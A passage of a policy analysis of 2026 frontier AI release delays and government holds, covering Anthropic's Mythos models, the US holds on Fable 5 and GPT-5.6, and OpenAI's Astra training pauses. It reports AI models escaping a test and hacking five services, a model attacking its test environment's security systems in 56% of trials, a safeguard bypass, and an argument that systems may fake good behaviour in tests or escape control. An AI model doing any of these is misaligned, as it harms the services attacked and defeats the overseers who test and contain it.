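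A large effect on development would still be hard to hide completely. If approval had delayed the start of each yearly generation of models by two months, and the delays had accumulated, China would have fallen six months further behind over three years, on top of any effect from the chip controls. An average gap of seven months does not rule that out, but it would leave very little for the shortage of chips to explain. A small effect is more plausible, through lost revenue, less user feedback and engineers' time spent on compliance. The data cannot separate a small effect from zero, because every Chinese company that serves the public faces the same rule, leaving no exempt chatbot makers for comparison.

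None of these delays applied to the developer of the world's best model in its home country. Italy shut OpenAI out of its market for four weeks, and American companies lost some European customers for a few months because of disputes with the EU, but they kept their staff, chips and most of their revenue. China's rule binds developers at home, but they were already behind the frontier, so delaying them could not lower it.

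## Four months of internal use before the release of Claude Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, one of the world's most capable models, from the US public because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February, and the public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Anthropic chose this delay itself and kept developing new models throughout, so the case is close to a pure release delay.

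### From internal use to Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs during training suggested that the model was very capable, and the company worried that the model might damage internal computer systems. Anthropic therefore spent 24 hours checking its behaviour before staff could use it widely, which the company had never done with a model before. An early version passed and went into internal use on 24 February.

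In later tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided not to release it generally, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require this.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The 11 launch partners included Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model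 for several weeks, so Anthropic had sole access for less than the six weeks between the start of internal use and the announcement.

Anthropic also said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and the June release did not change that, because Fable 5 was a new model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to vetted partners, but it comes with classifiers, programs that detect requests on risky subjects. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with hacking, for example, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two June models rates Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tasks and on tests of independent work.

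| Date in 2026 | Step | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal use of an early Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Announcement of Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Staff and more than 50 partner organisations |
| 9 June | Release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone for Fable 5, vetted partners for Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Expanded verification programme with three levels of access | Qualifying security professionals |

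For most work, the public waited 105 days, until 9 June, for a model of this class. For cybersecurity and advanced biology, the wait continued after that date except for users Anthropic had approved. A US export order restricted Fable 5 that same month.

The limits on biology matter most for estimates of lives lost to delay, because medical research depends on biology. Anthropic ran an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Outside graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams led by generalists beat all three teams led by specialists. The exercise was small and produced plans rather than laboratory results, but it suggests approved biologists could gain a lot from the unrestricted model. Anthropic restricted the model because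 the same ability could help a well-funded team design a weapon.

### How long models waited before

AI developers often release a model months after training it. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. He did not say which of the model's two versions he meant, so the wait could have been between two and nine months.

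These intervals start at different points. GPT-4's seven months include the later stages of training as well as safety testing, whereas the interval for Mythos Preview starts when staff got an early version that was still changing. The final version existed by 7 April at the latest, and the public waited nine weeks from that date for a model of that class.

Nine weeks is also a reasonable guess for how long the decision to hold the model delayed its release. Anthropic would not have released an unfinished version in February, but by 7 April it had a finished model, test results and a price list. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 index points a year, the frontier moves about 2.4 points in nine weeks and 4 points in 15 weeks.

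Openly withholding a finished model is much rarer than taking months to prepare one. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, names only one earlier model that its developer at first kept from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had no specific evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous and published the full model nine months later. Anthropic could point to flaws that Mythos Preview had found, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD.

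### Whether lost revenue slowed Anthropic

A release delay can slow the frontier if it costs the developer money that would have paid for research. Anthropic's reported run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $14 billion in February to over $47 billion in May, while the public had no Mythos-class model. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, which covers the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.56 billion in the second quarter. That leaves $4.73 billion for the first quarter, so revenue grew by about 145% between the two quarters. Fable 5 was on sale for at most the last 22 days of the second quarter.

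Growth slowed after the release. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He blames the slowdown on unpopular Opus models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable, and strong competition from OpenAI.

Even so, Anthropic's revenue might have grown faster still if Fable 5 had come out in April. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but a rough upper estimate is possible. Anthropic earned about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If a release nine weeks earlier had raised revenue by half throughout those weeks, which is a generous assumption, the company would have taken in about $4 billion more. That is 3% of the $131 billion that thezvi says it had on hand when it filed in October. Some customers who chose a competitor in the spring may have stayed there, which would add to the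 loss.

Investors did not wait for a public release either. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May, and that between April and June it had its first operating profit in at least six quarters. In April it also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company that can sign such contracts while withholding its best model is probably not cutting research for lack of sales. A smaller developer with one product and little cash might have to.

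Across the industry as a whole, progress depends even less on sales of the newest model. Cheaper chips and money from long-term investors also drive progress, and neither depends much on whether one model goes on sale in April or June. That dependence on sales may be growing, though, because AI companies now buy a large share of the most advanced chips.

### Feedback, computing power and access for rivals

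Users find faults and show a developer what to improve. During the hold, the model's users were Anthropic's staff and about 50 partner organisations, whose terms restricted them to cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore learned little about how the model would perform in a law firm or a hospital. It planned to make up for some of this lost feedback by first trying its new safeguards on a weaker Opus model. Anthropic also reports that its staff's use of the model exposed problems in its safety processes. There are no figures for the value of the missing feedback.

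Holding back a model also frees computing power, which could speed up research. Releasing Mythos Preview publicly would have meant answering requests from millions of people with a model that was larger and cost more to run than earlier Claude models. The $100 million of free use that Anthropic promised its partners equals less than 1% of its second-quarter revenue, so the limited release probably took up little capacity. Anthropic could have used the spare chips for experiments or to serve existing models to its fast-growing customer base, and it has not published how it divided them.

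The hold did not restrict access for Anthropic's own researchers, which probably matters more than either of these effects. Staff had Mythos Preview for all 15 weeks. METR estimated that about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress came from the company's own use of AI, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches. Mythos Preview's effect on research may still have been modest at first. Anthropic concluded in June that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and that even Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers.

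Outsiders, by contrast, could not use the model to write research code or analyse experiments, and rivals could not train their own models on its answers. This slows trailing developers more than the leader. Academic researchers who publish their results also lose access, which delays some ideas that would have helped everyone. The restriction on Mythos Preview was incomplete. Google, a direct competitor, was a Glasswing partner and had to rely on assurances from Anthropic and itself about permitted uses. Tech Trenches also reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

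A company can release a model without giving its rivals access. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation and for work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that run a large pretraining job. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier can stop people who ignore the terms. Anthropic says the restriction is for safety, because faster rivals might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. The restriction also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

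Probably almost none of the release delay carried over to Anthropic's next model. The best direct evidence is the strength of Mythos 5. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, Mythos Preview scored well above the trend line for earlier Claude models, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was above it by a similar amount. If the hold had slowed development much, Mythos 5 should have fallen closer to the line. Anthropic also released two Opus models in the meantime. However, fifteen weeks is a short period, and some of the tests behind the index are not public, so a slip of a week or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

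### How much of a lead Anthropic gave up

In a post of 21 October, Amodei wrote that through the delay Anthropic had also "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He was answering a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI, and listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer, so he had a reason to describe the loss as large. He did not say how he had measured the lead.

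Outside evidence suggests the lead was shorter than several months. A model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, roughly half the length of the 15-week hold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached the top in late April, about eight weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. When Fable 5 came out, it beat GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points. OpenAI had presumably also used GPT-5.5 internally before releasing it, which makes the gap between the two companies' best models shorter than eight weeks.

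Naam reached a similar view in April by converting Anthropic's internal scores to the scale of Epoch AI's index. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, he concluded that Mythos Preview had moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the conversion means much. thezvi accepts it but points out that Claude models usually do worse on the index than in practice, so Anthropic's real lead may have been larger.

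Anthropic held the model back because of its hacking ability, and the company's lead in hacking may have been different. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. By May, GPT-5.5 had succeeded in some attempts, as Mythos Preview had. This was less than three months after Mythos Preview entered internal use and about a month after its announcement.

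Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months in general ability. They seem to have taken longer to catch up in hacking. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with open weights, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Constantin. That was about six months after the Glasswing announcement, though GLM-5.3 may have had the ability for some time before Anthropic said so. Whether a model is open matters to defenders because OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests to GPT-5.5 and ban users, but nobody can supervise a model running on an attacker's own computers.

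GPT-5.5 Pro also shortened the wait for users who were willing to switch products. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, these users waited about eight weeks instead of 15 for nearly the same general ability, so pass-through was about half. Pass-through was 1 for someone who needed Claude, perhaps because their employer had approved no other product.

The lead that Amodei describes was mainly commercial, and a commercial lead lasts only while a company is selling something its competitors cannot match. Anthropic's technical lead depended on how fast competitors improved, and OpenAI would have finished GPT-5.5 whether or not Mythos Preview was on sale. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview on 7 April, it would have had a commercial lead for little more than two weeks before GPT-5.5 Pro arrived. Instead it had none, and when it released its first public model of this class,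 competitors' models were nearly level with it. This was a real loss to Anthropic, but it did not lower the frontier of AI capability.

### A model of release as a race

Economic theory offers a reason to expect trouble from rules that require such waits. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms that each decide when to release one AI system. The longer a firm develops its system, the better and safer it gets, with diminishing returns. The first firm to release wins more than half of the market. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

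e^(−*rt*) × *v* × *s*

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts future income, *v* is the value of its system to customers at that time, and *s* is its share of the market.

A firm with no rival would wait until further improvement no longer made up for the lost time. With a rival, each firm gains by releasing just before the other, so the release date gets earlier until being first is worth no more than following later with a better system. In Qi's example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. A firm with no rival would release after 2.40 units of time, when its system has reached 91% of the highest possible quality. With competition, the first release comes after 0.38 units, when quality is 32%. The best release time for society, after also accounting for the harm from unsafe systems, is 2.64 units.

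Suppose a regulator makes each firm wait 0.19 units between declaring its system finished and releasing it, and forbids changes to the system during the wait. The firms declare their systems finished earlier, at 0.19 units. They still release at 0.38, but quality drops to 17%.

Qi acknowledges that this result depends on several conditions, including that competition is intense and that firms cannot improve the system while they wait. If they can keep working on it, a mandatory wait delays the release and improves quality. A minimum quality standard also avoids the problem, because a firm gains nothing by declaring a poor system finished. Qi suggests that China's approval rule might cause the harmful kind of freeze but offers no evidence that it has.

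The paper's model fits the Mythos case badly. Mythos Preview was not frozen, and Anthropic used the time to build a successor and better safeguards. The model also assumes that better systems do less harm, but Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it was too capable in one area. The model does predict that a firm will wait longer after a large jump in ability than after a small improvement, as Anthropic did. But each firm in the model releases only one system and never uses it for research, so the model cannot show how a delay affects the next generation. The paper is a preliminary draft that has not been peer reviewed, and its numbers come from chosen assumptions rather than data on AI companies.

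### Lifland's argument against delaying release alone

Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for one day before giving it to staff and took 15 weeks to give the public anything similar. Lifland argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that this gets the priorities backwards. He is concerned that an AI system with harmful goals could take power, or that a small group could use AI to take power for itself.

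In his account, a company first uses an AI system internally to do much of the research that produces a more capable one. The company later releases the more capable system, which may then be able to take over. By that point it is probably too late to intervene, because the first system shaped its successor's goals before any pre-release safety test took place. *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland helped write, describes how this might happen. An AI called Agent-4 automates AI research and builds a successor that serves the wrong goals, and within months the company's leaders and the government defer to the successor.

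A long wait for release could also make the mistake more likely. If the public sees only older models, only the company and a few officials know what the newest systems can do. Voters, other officials and outside researchers have less reason to worry and less time to react, and they lack the best tools for studying AI safety or coordinating a response. If a model could nearly or fully automate AI research, Lifland would prefer that the company release it publicly before using it in its own research.

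One reply, which Lifland doubts, is that a careful company could test its most dangerous systems properly and never release one able to take over. Such a system might behave well during tests to pass them, or outmanoeuvre the people who decide on its release. It might also escape, or someone might steal it. A very useful system would also create strong commercial and political pressure for release.

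He is describing systems well beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its policy's threshold of compressing two years of AI progress into one, though it was less confident about this than for any earlier model. It also concluded that people, not AI, made the research advances behind the model's unusual gains. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about later holds than as a criticism of this one. No AI system has attempted anything of the kind, so the argument rests on reasoning and a fictional scenario.

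#### Misuse and time for defenders

The main concern with Mythos Preview was that a public release would give criminals the same tools as everyone else. Lifland accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but he finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years and thinks delay is more likely to do harm after that. A series of small releases lets people discover each new danger while it is still manageable, and lets many more defenders work on it than a company could select. If a company holds back several improvements then releases them together, society faces a larger jump with less preparation.

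He also thinks biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but that a company can block dangerous biology requests without getting in defenders' way. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often need the same help, because both start by looking for flaws. This makes a limited release to defenders more useful than filters in cybersecurity, at least until the most serious flaws are fixed.

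Lifland concludes that public release is generally better unless one cares mainly about human misuse over weeks or months. But weeks and months are what matter for unknown software flaws, because makers need time to write each fix and get users to install it. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws by April. Anthropic reports that the makers of OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and the Linux kernel had already fixed the ones it describes in those programs. If everyone had gained access on 7 April, attackers could have begun searching for the rest that day.

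Lifland nevertheless tentatively believes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because he sees little risk of a global catastrophe from a model at that level. That is a high bar for justifying a delay. A wave of attacks on hospitals and banks could do great damage without threatening civilisation, and avoiding it might well justify waiting nine weeks. But the benefit of waiting shrank quickly once GPT-5.5 could do similar work. By the summer, much of the hold's remaining benefit to defenders depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

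Some supporters of delay would go further and permanently keep public models well behind the best internal ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. Lifland thinks this is possible but would be expensive and take great discipline. Every leading developer would have to take part, since one public release at the frontier would remove the defenders' advantage.

#### Faster research by rivals

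Lifland thinks the most serious downside of public release may be that rivals use the model to speed up their own AI research. The most dangerous systems would then arrive sooner, and the leading developer would have less time to spend on safety. He guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside, and points to safeguards like Fable 5's, which are meant to block such uses while leaving the model available for other uses.

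His case depends heavily on how well those safeguards work in practice. A competitor can divide a project into harmless-looking requests, and much of AI research is ordinary programming that no classifier could block without angering customers. Anthropic designed its filter for a narrow range of frontier work and says most AI research should not trigger it. It also admits that it prioritized broad coverage over precision in all the new classifiers to launch sooner, so some legitimate users will have received answers from the weaker model.

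Lifland thinks it quite possible that delaying public release could also lead to slower development and internal use, which he wants more. A company that has accepted one kind of restraint may find the next easier, and a government that can hold back a release may later ask about development and internal use before release. He asks people who support release delays for this reason to say so openly. Anthropic's one-day review in February was a small step toward slowing internal use, since the company had never before made its staff wait for such a check.

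## The US government's holds on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government twice kept the public from using a frontier model that its developer had been ready to sell. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to customers that officials had approved. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. Anthropic itself had decided to hold back Mythos Preview earlier, but government officials decided on the June holds. The Commerce Department's order also shut some of Anthropic's own staff out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

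### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity ten days before the first hold. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing process and a voluntary arrangement with developers.

The tests are classified and measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those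 partners.

The 30 days therefore end in a limited release. The order sets no date for the public release that follows, no pass mark, and no procedure if officials find something alarming on the last day. It also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so a developer could release a model despite a bad result. The order does not limit training or internal use during the tests.

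A May draft would have given the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At the pace Epoch AI reports, frontier models improve by about 1.2 index points in 30 days. A developer that runs its own safety tests during those 30 days would lose less progress than that, and perhaps none.

### The two holds day by day

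Both holds began before the agencies had finished the new arrangement, so officials and companies improvised.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts both; Anthropic switches them off for all customers | |
| 24 June | | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff about the government's request |
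| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions and for Anthropic's foreign staff | About 20 approved customers get access |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws all the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 7 July | | OpenAI announces the public launch |
| 9 July | | Date set for the public launch |

The order to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law, which normally controls goods and technology that leave the country. The law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign person, anywhere, use either model.

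The order did not ban Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

The government restored access to Mythos 5 first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Lutnick's second letter, sent two weeks after the first, allowed access for more than 100 companies and government agencies. Other partners, including those abroad, had to wait longer. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

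The US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its public release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request to an American AI company. OpenAI executives told WIRED that the company sent officials a list of customers and received feedback on it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

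The request probably did not cause all 13 days of the wait. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the launch. The government's request added almost nothing to the wait if OpenAI would have held the launch for those tests anyway, but it added the full 13 days if OpenAI would have launched on 26 June and continued testing afterwards.

### Whether the nationality rule limited research

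The government's request to OpenAI concerned customers' access to the model. OpenAI's announcement of the limited release, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentions no restriction on training or on the company's own use of the model. The request delayed the release, but development could continue in the meantime.

Anthropic understood the order to cover its foreign employees, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the company kept them away from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter of 26 June supports this reading, since it specifically exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5. The exemption didn't mention Fable 5, but the two models have the same weights, so these employees could use the underlying model again after 14 days.

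The ban did not apply to every researcher born abroad. Export law counts permanent residents as "US persons", so Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at the company who holds a green card, was exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. The ban mainly affected people on temporary visas and staff in other countries, while American employees in the United States were not affected.

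For two weeks, then, a rule about access was also a limit on research. If a share *f* of researchers loses the best model for *d* days, and each gets a fraction *p* less done with older models, the company loses roughly

*f* × *p* × *d*

days of research. Suppose the ban covered 30% of Anthropic's researchers and made them 10% less productive. Over 14 days, the company would lose about 0.4 days. If it covered half of them and cost each 30% of their output, the loss would be 2.1 days. These percentages are invented, but even the second pair gives a pass-through to research of only 0.15.

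The formula would underestimate the loss if only a few people could run an important system and the ban covered them. It also leaves out the time staff spent on daily talks with the government and on new safeguards. But the hold also freed computing power for experiments, as the hold on Mythos Preview had.

Neither hold required a developer to stop training, but a longer or broader nationality rule could have slowed it considerably. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), warns that on a broad reading, companies might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reports that officials had already considered barring foreigners from work on advanced AI models in early discussions of the June executive order, though the idea never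 reached a draft. A permanent ban of that kind would delay development even if every customer kept access.

### The government's reasons and the evidence for them

Lutnick told Anthropic that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning, Axios reports. A separate worry was that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, that was too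 closely linked to China.

Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed there was a factual basis for the government's action, according to Gorge News Center. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

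Anthropic's tests support him. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it using publicly available models.

These tests show that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but they don't rule out that the same trick could have unlocked something harder. Anthropic says the trick exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of them. Officials may have had other evidence, but Anthropic says they at first gave it only a verbal account of a narrow bypass. On the public evidence, Amazon's report was a good reason to fix a safeguard but a weak one for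 withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.

The fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the model was slightly less useful to some users after the hold than before it.

The White House's cyber and science offices requested the limits on GPT-5.6, and the case for them rested on the model's general hacking ability. OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety rules, because in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers it found flaws and parts of an attack but never completed one. The company accepted that tests cannot cover every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in stages.

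### Who should choose the customers

Altman did not object to extensive testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, as TechCentral reports. Officials could have met his objection by testing the model for the same two weeks without reviewing any customers. They presumably used a list to let companies that defend important networks start early, which would have been impossible if every customer had to wait.

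Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later gave her criticism some support. He told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the Anthropic order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

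The order's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order before the month ended.

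The White House denied that it had approved GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. Altman had told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Both accounts can be accurate. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but the request was hard to refuse because OpenAI had just seen the government force its main competitor to withdraw a flagship model. The word "voluntary" in the executive order therefore may not predict how long future releases take.

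Anthropic does not oppose giving the government power to block releases, but it wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. To settle the dispute, it promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with their tests, and a share of its computing power. Keeping these promises could delay its later releases, although government tests run alongside the company's own would add little delay.

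### What users lost

Most people lost little from the hold on Fable 5. They had had access for only three days, so few had come to depend on it, whereas Italians had used ChatGPT for four months before Italy banned it. Older Claude models and all competing products still worked. Someone who switched to GPT-5.5 Pro spent 19 days with a model only about three weeks of progress behind Fable 5.

The two holds also overlapped. If GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Fable 5, and OpenAI would otherwise have released it to everyone on 26 June, people willing to switch would have gone 14 days without a model of that class. The request to OpenAI made them wait five more days, until Fable 5 returned on 1 July. They could then use Fable 5 while they waited for GPT-5.6. OpenAI was also holding back two cheaper models in the same series. One, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so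 its delay mainly meant customers paid more for similar performance.

Security teams that relied on Mythos 5 probably lost more per person. They went at least two weeks without the model that Anthropic considered the best at finding and exploiting software flaws, while attackers who didn't have access to it lost nothing. If a hospital's supplier would have found and fixed a flaw with the model during those weeks, the hospital stayed exposed for longer, even if very few ordinary users noticed the hold.

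Anthropic could probably afford the interruption. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days of the second quarter, so nearly all of the company's revenue that quarter must have come from older models. A startup that had built its product on Fable 5 might have suffered far more from 19 days without it.

To measure the harm properly, economists would need records of what people used Fable 5 for between 9 and 12 June, which tools they turned to afterwards, and how much more slowly or poorly they did the same work. Anthropic switched the model off everywhere at once, so economists cannot compare one country with its neighbours the way they did for Italy, but they could compare early users of Fable 5 with similar customers who had not tried it. For GPT-5.6, they could compare the approved customers with others on OpenAI's list, although officials did not choose at random.

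For security teams, the useful figures would be how many serious flaws they found each week and how long they took to fix them. For research, Anthropic would have to disclose how many people the nationality rule shut out and how much they had used the model. An estimate of lives lost would require identifying a medical project that finished later because it needed Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 during those weeks and could not use an older model instead.

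## OpenAI's paused training and cancelled release of Astra models

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models. It released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both with limits on their hacking abilities, and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The training pauses delayed development, whereas the government's hold on GPT-5.6 in June had only delayed customers' access. These events are easy to confuse because the models have similar names, and news reports often merged them into one slowdown.

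### What OpenAI stopped in August

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It soon let them run code again in a safer way, then checked the remaining jobs one at a time before letting them resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

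GPT-6 Astra had no part in the break-in, but on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, it may not release a model at the lower "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards while it develops the model, even if it never plans to release it. GPT-5.6 had reached only High, so the framework restricted its release, but Astra's possible Critical rating meant that the framework could also delay training and research.

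OpenAI stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, engineers had still not moved many Astra jobs to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research first, so safety researchers may have regained access to the model before colleagues who were trying to make it more capable.

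OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. It gave no exact dates, but the pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and seems to have ended by 18 August. The company delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the delay could not have weakened the September model. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It did not mention a halt to pretraining in any of its posts from these weeks.

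Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, though the headline describes only a release delay. Both descriptions can be correct, but a reader who saw only the headline would think that research had carried on as usual.

The new monitoring may delay OpenAI more than the pause did. Automated systems now monitor models during training and testing, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. During RL, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and OpenAI now monitors all of these attempts if the model is capable enough and uses tools. If a 12-week training run consisted entirely of such attempts and OpenAI had no spare chips, monitoring would extend it to 14.4 weeks. Real runs include other work, so the delay is smaller,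 but it recurs with each run for as long as the monitoring continues.

### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted functions

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in one expert test, the model found an attack that takes over a computer as soon as a well-protected browser opens a single file. The company still judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

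The release came 27 days after OpenAI's first warning about Astra. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but does not give the original release date. Ordinary testing would have taken some of the 27 days, so the warning probably delayed the public release by less than four weeks.

At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For those defenders, the restriction worked like a release delay on one function. Most other people could use the model straight away, though the safeguards could interrupt some users' harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

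The delay may have improved safety somewhat. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself. It credits several long-running research projects for Astra's better behaviour, so the improvement may have been largely under way before the pause.

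### Eleven days in September

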